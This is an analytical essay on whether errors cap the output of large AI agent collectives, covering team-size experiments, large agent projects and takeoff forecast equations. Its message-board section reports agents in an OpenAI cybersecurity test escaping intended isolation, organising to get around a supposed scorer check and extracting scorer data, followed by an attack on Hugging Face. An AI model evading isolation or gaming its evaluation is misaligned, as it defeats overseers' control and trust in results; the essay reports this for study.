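| Every result needs time from a checker with fixed capacity | Stops at that capacity |
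| Harm per result keeps rising until it reaches 1 − e | Peaks and then falls |

Errors put a ceiling on what adding agents can achieve only if at least one of the last three rows applies and the laboratory can't get around it. For open-ended research, the most likely of these is a checker with fixed capacity, since only a few experts can judge the results. For work with good automatic tests, there would be a ceiling only if parts that everyone uses contained errors of a kind that every check misses.

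*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical treatment of when an intelligence explosion would happen, makes a similar distinction. Moving a constant share of automated researchers from improving AI to other work, such as oversight, delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. With the paper's central estimates, growth becomes only exponential if the share rises with capability, reaching 47% when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable. If all of that other work were checking, the agents would spend 0.9 hours checking for each hour of research at the first level of capability and nearly six hours at the second.

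Better technology can also raise a ceiling. Trammell gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example of a tool that lets one project make good use of more computing at once. Better checks would also raise the ceiling in the model with h = kN, where halving the share of errors that get through doubles the number of agents at which output peaks. The ceiling limits a laboratory only if it is below the number of agents the laboratory can afford to run. A peak at 45,000 agents would limit a company with enough chips for a million, but a peak at 370 million would not.

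## What controlled experiments and simulated societies show

Researchers have begun to measure directly what extra agents add by giving the same task to groups of different sizes, mostly with fewer than ten agents and occasionally with up to 100. Differences in how much computing each agent had, and in whether the agents could check their progress as they worked, explain much of the apparent contradiction between the results.

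### Teams that split a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organizing agents. The first version covered 180 combinations of model, benchmark and organization on four benchmarks, and the April 2026 version covers 260 on six. The simplest arrangement is a single agent. Independent agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them. Centralized agents report to an orchestrator, which divides the task and checks their work. Decentralized agents debate until they agree, and hybrid teams combine an orchestrator with some direct messages between the other agents.

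Every arrangement had the same total budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so each agent in a team had fewer tokens than a single agent working alone. Teams still did much better on a finance benchmark. Single agents succeeded on 34.9% of the questions and centralized teams on 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. These questions are easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while another goes through a company's filings and a third looks at its operations.

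On PlanCraft, where agents craft items in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, hybrid teams 34.6% and independent teams 17.0%. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. This used up tokens and left a third agent to do the only necessary work. Across all six benchmarks, gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average.

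The agents in this study shared a fixed amount of computing, so each member of a larger team had less. The losses therefore bear on whether to use that computing for one agent that thinks for a long time or for several that think briefly. They don't show that adding agents lowers a collective's output when each new agent gets as much computing as the others, as it normally would in a laboratory. The same limit applies to the results on team size, where Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine, because each of the nine also had a smaller share of the computing.

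Kim and colleagues found that teams offer little once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. Of their findings, this one held up best in the statistical tests, and it fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark they added in the later version. Better models therefore make teams less useful on any particular benchmark, but a laboratory would give better models harder problems.

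### What the 17-fold error figure means

The study claims that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized agents only 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed 53.4% of the time, and a team that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often.

Kim and colleagues describe the ratio as a measure of the extra computation that coordination failures cause. They estimated it from the tokens in the agents' working records, but their main text doesn't give a formula. They also report a ratio of actual failure rates, about 1.1 to 1.3. The study's average success rates imply even smaller differences between teams and single agents.

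| Arrangement | Average success rate | Failures relative to a single agent | Reported error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 isn't good evidence that errors spread between agents, either. Independent agents never see each other's work, so one agent's mistake can't mislead another. The mistake can only pass into the combined answer, and it can do that because the aggregator doesn't compare what the agents found. Once the researchers accounted for other differences between the arrangements, such as efficiency, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

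The study's factual error rates are more useful. When agents checked each other's work, the rate was 22.7% lower on average than for a single agent, and 31.4% lower on the finance questions, where numbers are easier to verify. When agents worked independently, it was 4.6% higher than for a single agent. So checking helped, but not by much. In the earlier model where each error does more harm in a larger collective, checks that caught 22.7% of errors would raise the number of agents at which output peaks by only 29%, while checks that caught 90% would raise it tenfold.

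### Teams that can verify their progress

Giving each agent a full budget is a better way to find out what extra agents add. Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley did this in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026). They compared teams with the best result from the same number of agents working separately. The agents in a team were identical, had no manager and shared a log. The researchers instructed them to start with different approaches, and to adopt a colleague's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

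The first test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 8.0% of the games on average, while the best of five separate agents solved 2.2%. It would take 33 separate agents to match a team of five, and 13 to match a team of three. By this measure, returns increased between three agents and five. But the teams of five solved only four different games out of 25, and on seven games they got less far than separate agents.

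On two of the games, a single agent did worse than a team of five even when the researchers gave it as many actions as the whole team. On one, the team succeeded in 15% of trials and the single agent in none. On the other, the team succeeded in 65% of trials, while the single agent's success rate was never above 10%. But when five agents had to split one agent's normal budget, they did worse than the single agent on both games, much like the teams on PlanCraft.

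In the test most like research, agents tried to build the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours, the best team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had a program of 1,957 bytes. The best of four agents working separately reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution is 2,461 bytes. The team was behind for about the first hour. Then one agent found a way to reuse the same small set of weights nine times, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes and began improving different parts of it.

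Sharing a log also helped one team rescue an idea that looked like a failure. The task was to pack irregular shapes into a small rectangle, and one agent proposed favoring positions where a new shape would touch those already placed. The first agent's version was slow and barely improved the score for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the description in the log, without reading the code, and its improvements took the team past the previous record. So a poor first test doesn't always make a group abandon a good idea, at least when another agent can retry it within minutes.

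Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task requires ten improvements in a row, and a lone agent takes one day on average to find each. If the waiting times are exponentially distributed, a single agent needs ten days on average, and the first of four separate agents finishes after about seven. A team of four needs only 2.5 days, because all four move on as soon as any of them finds the next improvement. If the four agents think so much alike that they search only as fast as two, the team needs five days.

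In this model, doubling the number of agents always doubles the team's speed, as long as they search independently. But the model also assumes that agents can tell at once whether an improvement is real. If they couldn't, they would sometimes all adopt a false one.

The researchers tested agents on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where feedback is less reliable because agents can often check only some of the requirements. In one task, agents had to set up a mailing list, but the test they could see covered subscribing but not delivering messages or unsubscribing. Single agents solved 52.5% of tasks, teams of two solved 60.7%, and the better of two separate attempts solved 62.4%. This fits the idea that teams need reliable checks, but the evidence is weak because there were only a few trials and the final grader picked the better of the two separate attempts, whereas a team could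 submit only one.

Even where teams do better, the improvement may not justify the extra resources. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that teams beat single agents on the benchmark ProgramBench, but used more computing and took longer to finish.

### Groups of up to 100 agents

The idea that returns level off in large groups dates back to at least 2024, when Qian and colleagues studied fixed networks that could contain more than a thousand agents. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance in that study followed a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens.

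Wang and colleagues ran larger teams on longer tasks. Agents had 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips or formalizing a mathematical proof, and could score their work at any time. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, which is small by current standards. Teams of ten agents shared a forum and usually beat the best of ten agents working separately. On a task to classify the nodes of a network, for example, the average team scored 79.0, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1.

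Much larger teams did worse. On all four tasks where the researchers tried them, scores fell between 64 agents and 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two tasks, the team of 100 scored below the best of 100 agents that never communicated. Past some size, adding agents seems to reduce what the group achieves, but each team size had only one to five runs. The forum's index also listed only new and unread posts for the largest teams, so their agents may have overlooked useful older ones.

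False results probably weren't the main cause of the decline, because each team's score came from a submission that the scorer measured. Wang and colleagues blame copying, which pulls a large team towards one solution. In one run, six of an agent's eight teammates resubmitted its new best solution within ten minutes, which is closer to duplication than to error. But agents also tagged their forum posts with words such as "FAIL", and a false report of failure could narrow the search too. The final scores can't show how much of the decline came from copying and how much from false reports.

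Separate teams also benefit from luck in a way that one large team can't. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten teams should be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average team. On the network task, teams of ten averaged 79 with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, which gives an expected best score of 92. One team of 100 would have to average 92 to match that.

This comparison suits problems where only the best solution matters. In AI research, a laboratory can often use several teams' discoveries together, so keeping one and discarding the other nine would waste a lot of work. Still, separate research teams also limit how far an error can spread.

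Adding an orchestrator to manage the teams made them perform worse. On the three tasks Wang and colleagues report, teams whose members communicated only through an orchestrator did worse than separate agents at every budget. Cursor had more success with planners, but its planners could start sub-planners, while in Wang's teams every finding had to pass through a single orchestrator.

Anthropic has tested similar numbers of agents with a much stronger model. The newsletter Understanding AI summarizes the results from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's September 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and adding more agents helped much less. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up given more time. The newsletter doesn't name the tasks or give the scores.

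The other 90 agents may have made progress much faster, which is what matters for AI progress, even though the final scores differed little. If a task has a highest possible score, any group that keeps improving will eventually get close to it, so a much faster group can finish with only a slightly higher score.

Understanding AI reports Toby Ord's estimate that groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents have a λ between 0.5 and 0.7, similar to estimates for human teams. If that range also held for Opus 5.5, 100 agents would work roughly three to five times as fast as ten, and ten agents would need about six to ten hours to do what 100 did in two. The newsletter suggests that λ could be higher in AI research, because Park and colleagues found that teams helped most on long tasks where agents can check their progress. A higher λ seems plausible for work such as speeding up training, but less so for research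 that only experts can judge.

### Simulated societies

Some simulations have far more agents than any of these teams. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) cites OASIS, which simulates social interaction among a million agents, and another project that simulates elections. Large populations were still rare when the survey *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) warned that hallucinations and misunderstandings could distort information as it spread through a society of agents. It also predicted that coordination would get harder as the number of agents grew.

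Results from simulations that imitate people are hard to apply to AI researchers, even when the simulations are large. Real voters believe some false rumors, so a realistic simulation of an election should include agents that believe them too. A laboratory wants agents that reject false claims. If 30% of simulated voters accepted a rumor, the simulation might be accurate, but a laboratory couldn't use that figure to predict how many of its agents would accept a false result when they could rerun the experiment.

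The number of agents that believe something false is also a poor measure of lost output, because many false beliefs don't affect what the agents produce. To test the error argument, researchers would have to give a simulated society tasks with known answers and measure the quality of the agents' work as well as their beliefs. With thousands of agents, such a study could show whether a larger group is more likely to spread an error or to notice it.

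### How close the experiments come to AI research

The table compares the experiments on groups of agents. A "score" means that the agents or researchers could measure how good a solution was without knowing the best possible one.

| Study | Agents | Models | Tasks | Known right answer | Checks during the work | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1–9 | Nine, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Six benchmarks | Yes | Other agents, in some teams | 81% better to 70% worse than one agent |
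| Park and colleagues, main tests | 1–5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol | Games, packing, compression | Games only; others had a score | Levels cleared or a score | Teams beat separate agents |
| Park and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | 1–2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Command-line tasks | Yes | Often partial | No gain over separate agents |
| Wang and colleagues | 1–100 | Mainly Qwen3.8-27B | 12 optimization tasks | No, but a score | A score at any time | Small teams in parallel usually did best |
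| Anthropic, as reported by Understanding AI | 1–100 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not named | Not stated | Not stated | Most of the gain by 10; 100 were faster |

These groups are all far smaller than the workforce that forecasters have in mind. The longest runs lasted four days, so errors had little time to accumulate.

Many of the models are also out of date. Sonnet 4.6 could rarely solve an ARC-AGI-3 game alone, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-6 Astra now does so easily. Better models might notice more errors, or they might make errors that are harder to notice. The earlier studies in which researchers planted false claims don't settle this, because they show how such claims spread, not how often agents would produce them on their own.

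The biggest gap in these experiments is that none measures the loss from errors separately from the loss from duplication. With up to 100 agents, the losses seem to come more from agents copying each other, waiting for each other or splitting a budget than from false results accumulating. But most of the tasks had a score that would expose false results, so these experiments were unlikely to find the problem that, according to the error argument, would arise in open-ended research.

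### An experiment with growing populations

Trammell proposes an experiment that would more closely resemble AI research. Researchers would give increasingly large populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measure how much progress each population made in a fixed period. They could see at what population size extra agents mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

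Returns to adding agents can diminish for two reasons. Suppose 1,000 agents make training 20% faster in a week, while 100 agents make it 10% faster. The larger group may have wasted effort because its members got in each other's way, or it may have found the easy improvements early and spent the rest of the week on hard ones. Trammell stresses that the experimental design has to separate these explanations. One way would be to compare how long each group takes to make training 10% faster, since both would then have made the same amount of progress.

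The researchers would also have to decide how many chips each population gets for its experiments. If 1,000 agents had to share the chips that 100 had used, they might spend most of the week waiting for trials to finish. If every agent had its own chips, the experiment would measure the combined effect of adding agents and chips. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show the effect of adding agents to a laboratory whose chips are already busy.

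Adding a second version of each run could let the experiment measure how much harm errors do, which it wouldn't do as proposed. In the first version, agents would share an ordinary log. In the second, the organizers would rerun every reported result on separate chips and correct the log before other agents read it. Chance variation between training runs would produce some errors, so the organizers wouldn't need to plant any.

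If the corrected log made every population 25% faster, errors would be causing the same proportional loss at every size. If it made 10 agents 5% faster, 100 agents 25% faster and 1,000 agents twice as fast, the loss would be growing with the number of agents, as the error argument claims. The organizers could also count how often agents unknowingly ran the same experiment, which would give a separate estimate of duplication.

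Even this would probably understate how much errors harm research that has no good score. NanoGPT runs are short enough to repeat thousands of times, so the organizers could correct the log. They couldn't do the same for research that takes experts days to judge.

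## What large working collectives show

Companies have run collectives of hundreds or thousands of agents on projects that lasted hours or days. Nobody designed these projects to measure the effect of errors, but three of them left enough evidence to tell how some mistakes affected the work and whether anything corrected them.

### Rebuilding a database from its manual

Cursor's first large project was a web browser that agents built from scratch. It worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes a later test in which agents had to use the 835-page manual for SQLite, a database, to rebuild it in the programming language Rust. Cursor cut off the agents' internet access and withheld SQLite's code and tests. It graded the results with sqllogictest, a collection of millions of database queries with known answers,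 and never told the agents it existed.

Cursor ran the task on its old harness and a new one, with the same models and the same amount of time. When Grok 4.5 did all the work, the old harness performed so badly that Cursor paused the run before its second hour ended.

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Under two hours | Four hours |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
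| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

A merge conflict happens when two agents change the same part of a file and the software that combines their work can't determine which version to keep. Both changes may be correct, but Cursor's workers usually either overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. The old run ended up with three SQL packages because planners had duplicated each other's work.

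The old run made 68,000 commits (saved sets of changes), at roughly 70 times the new run's pace. If the new run kept a steady pace, it made about 1,900 commits in four hours. On that estimate, it had at most one conflict for every two commits, compared with about one per commit in the old run. So most of the fall in conflicts came from agents making far fewer changes.

Cursor tried four combinations of models. After four hours, the databases built with the new harness passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and those built with the old one passed between 11% and 77%. Every run with the new harness eventually passed all the tests. One run with the old harness, in which Fable 5 did the planning and the less expensive Composer 2.5 did the rest, also passed them all, but it took 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 with the new harness. In that run, the old harness's problems slowed the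 work and added a lot of unnecessary code, but they didn't prevent the database from eventually passing every test.

### What Cursor changed

Both harnesses kept Cursor's division between planners and workers. Planners never write code, so the details don't crowd the goal out of their context.

In the new harness, planners have to make the design decisions themselves and ensure that the same question isn't decided separately in two parts of the project. They record each decision in a shared design document, and any code that depends on it includes a reference that the compiler checks. When two planners contradict each other, another agent merges their documents, and the references show which code has to change. A research collective could trace the effects of a faulty scoring script in the same way.

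Cursor now has a neutral agent resolve merge conflicts. It had earlier removed an integrator because it slowed everybody down, but the new agent steps in only when changes conflict. Agents may also break core code on purpose if they leave a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and each agent that hits a failure can read the comment and update its own part.

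The new harness also uses several kinds of reviewer. Some see a worker's full record, some see only its output, and others see only the code. Cursor also tried reviewers that ran on different models, which should help because copies of one model tend to miss the same mistakes. Lin reports that no type of reviewer caught everything, but different types worked well together, and reviewing took much less compute than the work under review. He suspects this was a major reason for the quality of the runs.

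That suspicion is hard to test, because Cursor changed many things at once and hasn't published how many errors the reviewers caught. The figures are also Cursor's own, about its own product, and seem to come from one run of each combination. Cursor had planned to include GPT-5.6 Sol but replaced it with GPT-5.5 after Sol's runs got out of control, so the new harness doesn't work for every model without adjustment.

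The task was easier to check than most research because SQLite already exists and its manual describes what it should do. The models had also probably seen its public code in training. The new harness is good evidence that better organisation can remove losses that look like a limit on the number of agents, but it is weaker evidence about projects where nobody knows what the finished product should do.

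### Ten thousand agents on one theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

The agents worked in groups and could message only within their own group. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, for a fluid without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution to start from. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and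 it finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

Separate groups limit how far an error can spread, but an error in the ideas that Codex passed on could have reached every group. OpenAI hasn't said how many false lemmas the agents produced or how much work they threw away. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on this problem, almost certainly more than any one agent could have read. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to turn the proof into Lean code after the agents had finished, so until then the agents probably checked their work mostly by running code and reading each other's arguments.

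Lean accepted the formal proof, which gave mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine. But a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that when OpenAI later claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, five outside physicists did this check without claiming to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

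The written Navier–Stokes proof is less secure than the Lean code. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* quotes the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink, who doubted in September that anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper. In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean code doesn't follow the paper's argument. For example, one lemma in the paper gives a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it doesn't establish the paper's stronger claim. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

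A model can easily create a mismatch between a written proof and its formal version by correcting the argument as it translates it. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x + 1)(x − 1)². When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

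So a collective may be able to build safely on a checked theorem but not on the paper that explains it. An agent that borrowed the four-derivative lemma from the paper would be relying on a claim that the Lean proof may not cover.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. In November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* called the mismatch unlikely to be fatal. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*, the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize for the problem requires two years of publication in a qualifying outlet and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

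### How many agents the proof needed

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said he had no evidence that the proof needed 10,000 agents, according to Understanding AI. Perhaps 1,000 would have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tried because runs of this size cost so much. The smaller number is plausible because most of the improvement in the scaling runs with Claude Opus 5.5 came from the first ten agents.

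The meaning of "nearly as well" matters a great deal. Assuming all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, 1,000 agents would have needed about 12 days to make the same progress if λ was 0.5, the bottom of Ord's range for GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 18 days if λ was 0.7. If 1,000 agents could also have finished in 88 hours, the other 9,000 added nothing and the collective had reached a ceiling. The single run is consistent with all of these possibilities.

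Brown gave less than 10% of the credit for the proof to the multi-agent approach and most of the rest to the model. He works on multi-agent systems, so he had little reason to understate their contribution. But his figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, and OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version of the model partway through, which makes the contributions even harder to separate. Understanding AI suggests that Brown may have meant that one copy of the model would have found the proof eventually, in which case the large collective may still have saved a lot of time.

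### A false belief on a shared message board

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the cybersecurity skills of a large number of agents. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. These messages are a rare record of a large collective that nobody had planned, though the incident is better known for the attack on Hugging Face that followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed the messages in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

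At least one serious mistake spread through the messages. The agents had wrongly concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would examine how each of them had reached its answer. The agent that started the message board passed this belief on to a newcomer, which became the main coordinator, and for a time most of the activity on the board was aimed at getting around the supposed check.

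Agents had no easy way to find out that they were wrong. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others its score. The agents resorted to scripts that sent back information about the scorer after a run had ended. Adding agents in this situation put more of them to work on the wrong problem without giving the collective the one observation that would have shown whether it was wrong.

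Agents also got in each other's way. The coordinator wrote in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts". It sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. To protect shared files and tools, agents adopted terms such as HOLD, VETO and "owner", but these didn't always work, and some disagreements turned into open conflict. In a summary of the investigation, MINT Research adds that one agent gave the others only about forty seconds to object to a change, and that an agent set up a personal mailbox because the board's main list had grown to 14 megabytes.

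Wijk and colleagues still think the collective reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. So the agents gained something from working together, even though much of their effort was based on a mistake.

### Agents as analysts

The investigators also faced an error problem. They had six days at OpenAI to study 1.2 million message board entries and about 1,300 agents' records, most of which were very long. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, many of which directed large trees of sub-agents, and spent about $400,000 on computing.

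These agents wrote well over a thousand pages but often failed to highlight the most important findings. They made errors and poor judgments that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and the investigators expect others remain. The agents often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and this may have been worse because Sol was also one of the models under investigation. MINT Research adds that the agents left out evidence and were too confident. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written better calibrated reports.

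At three minutes a page, one person could read a thousand pages in about 50 hours, so three people could just about have done the reading. Checking the claims was much harder, because a message or a line of reasoning often made sense only with a lot of surrounding context. More analysts would have produced more claims for the same three people to check. A fixed number of trustworthy checkers could limit a collective, and of all these cases, this one comes closest to that situation.

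Even so, the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without agents. Different prompts improved the analysis somewhat. The investigators also revised their report substantially after OpenAI supplied more complete data, so some early gaps came from missing records and better analysts couldn't have filled them.

### Firm checks, but no comparison of sizes

The database and the theorem both had a firm check from outside the collective, but only after the agents had done the work. Cursor's agents never saw sqllogictest, and Lean checked a finished proof. These agents must therefore have corrected enough of their own mistakes along the way to reach a sound result. The message board and the analysts had no such check, and in both cases false conclusions survived for some time. We would expect this if errors accumulate mainly where results are hard to test, although the cases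 also differ in their models, harnesses and amount of planning.

Published cases also tend to be successes. OpenAI tried its agents on all the open Millennium problems and reported a solution to one. The agents may have failed on the others because errors accumulated, the problems were too hard, or OpenAI moved the agents elsewhere.

None of the three cases varied the number of agents alone, so they can't show how the loss from errors changes with size. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that varied the number from 10 to 80 and gave each collective 12 hours to build a fantasy game for the web. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the number of agents grew, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Newer models got most of their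 changes in. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this largely by staying out of each other's files, while Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes.

All the games were bad, though. They ran at unplayable speeds, and their interfaces were baffling. A collective can therefore get much better at combining its work without producing anything good, if nothing in the process checks for what people want.

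Agents did better when they didn't rely on each other's results. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and review each other's findings. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws at a roughly constant rate. In the parts of the code that separate agents had also searched, the group and the separate agents found about as many flaws per token. An agent that misses a flaw doesn't affect the others' findings, but a bad decision about how a game works can spoil everything other agents build around it.

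Without a firm check, a collective also has to listen to the one agent that knows better. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, and each agent also had some facts the others lacked. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, even though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A larger collective is more likely to contain an agent that could expose an error, but this helps only if the others change their minds.

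Cursor's database task would be a good way to measure the effect of the number of agents directly. Cursor could vary that number while keeping the model and the new harness fixed, and repeat each run with the reviewers switched off. The cheapest of its four combinations cost $1,339. Science News reported that OpenAI's researchers put the cost of the Navier–Stokes run far higher, in the millions of dollars. Testing thousands of agents would take a bigger project, since one of the finished databases had only 4,645 lines of code.

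## What an error limit would change in takeoff forecasts

Takeoff forecasts estimate how fast AI would improve once AI systems do the research. Most rely on a feedback loop in which AI researchers improve the software they run on. Errors could make almost no difference to this loop, delay it a little or stop it from accelerating, depending on how the resulting losses change as the number of agents grows.

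### The feedback equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, and let L be the amount of research labour. The standard equation is

growth rate of A = k · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here λ is the parallelizability exponent, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and k is a constant. The growth rate rises with the number of researchers but falls as software improves because the easy improvements have already been made. With β at 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29%.

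When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the version of Forethought's toy model where the second doubling takes three papers instead of two, β is about 0.58, which is why progress accelerated with λ = 1 but not with λ = 0.5.

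The table applies the three strengths of the error argument to a loop with β = 0.5. In the first row, λ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes six months, which is Forethought's rough estimate of how long AI software was taking to double in efficiency in early 2025.

| Months taken by | First doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.7, no extra errors | 6.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 35 |
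| λ = 0.7, constant 20% loss | 7.0 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 41 |
| λ = 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 11 | 84 |
| Fixed ceiling, reached at the start | 6.0 | 8.5 | 136 | 449 |

A constant loss of 20% of the collective's effective scale delays a thousandfold improvement in software by about six months. It lowers k but doesn't change either exponent, so it can't turn acceleration into a slowdown. A large enough constant loss can still affect a forecast more than the exponents do. If errors wasted 90% of the effective scale, growth would still accelerate, but the ten doublings would take more than 14 years, about twice as long as in the row with λ = 0.4.

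Cutting λ from 0.7 to 0.4 turns acceleration into a slowdown. The full effect is larger than the table shows, because both collectives in the table start at the same pace. A thousand agents work 126 times as fast as one at λ = 0.7 but only 16 times as fast at λ = 0.4, so a laboratory that began with a thousand agents would also start at about one-eighth the pace.

Under a fixed ceiling, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last because improvements get harder to find. Software still improves, but the tenth doubling takes 11 years.

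A ceiling that rises has a milder effect. With β = 0.5, growth keeps accelerating if the ceiling on the pace of research rises by more than 41% each time the software doubles. In the earlier model where each error does more harm in a larger collective, the highest possible output is inversely proportional to the share of errors that get past the checks, so each doubling would have to cut that share by more than 29%. If the ceiling comes from a fixed number of human reviewers, cheaper agents won't raise it, but AI reviewers that people could trust would.

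The equation can't hold indefinitely, because in the first row of the table the doubling times shrink so quickly that the software would become infinitely good after about 46 months. The equation is more useful for judging whether growth would begin to accelerate than for predicting where it would end.

### Human research already contains errors

In the Forethought report with the toy model, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson think that acceleration is likely. They compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research labour behind it has grown. When software improves at a steady rate, the gain from extra researchers must offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software. Dividing the growth rate of software by that of labour therefore gives λ/β, and a ratio above 1 means acceleration. For instance, if software doubled every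 six months and research labour every nine, the ratio would be 1.5.

Eth and Davidson put the most weight on language models. They cite an Epoch estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. The cost of running models of a given quality fell faster, halving about every 3.6 months from November 2021, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins contributed. They settled on a halving time of six months for both.

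Other fields improved at very different rates. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition and every 25 days for the video game Dota, while nearly half of the algorithm classes in a broader survey hardly improved on large problems. But efficiency measures leave out entirely new abilities, which Eth and Davidson think may have contributed more to AI progress than efficiency gains. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically better ones within months, even without new chips.

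They examine two major obstacles, the computing needed for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. They think that both would slow progress but that workarounds might still allow an explosion.

The estimate of λ/β in this forecast already includes the effect of human error, because it is based on the measured rate of software improvement. The human researchers who produced that improvement wrote faulty code, believed false results and spent time reviewing each other's work. Subtracting a further loss for errors would count that effect twice. If AI collectives of every size lost as much to errors as human groups of the same size, the forecast wouldn't change.

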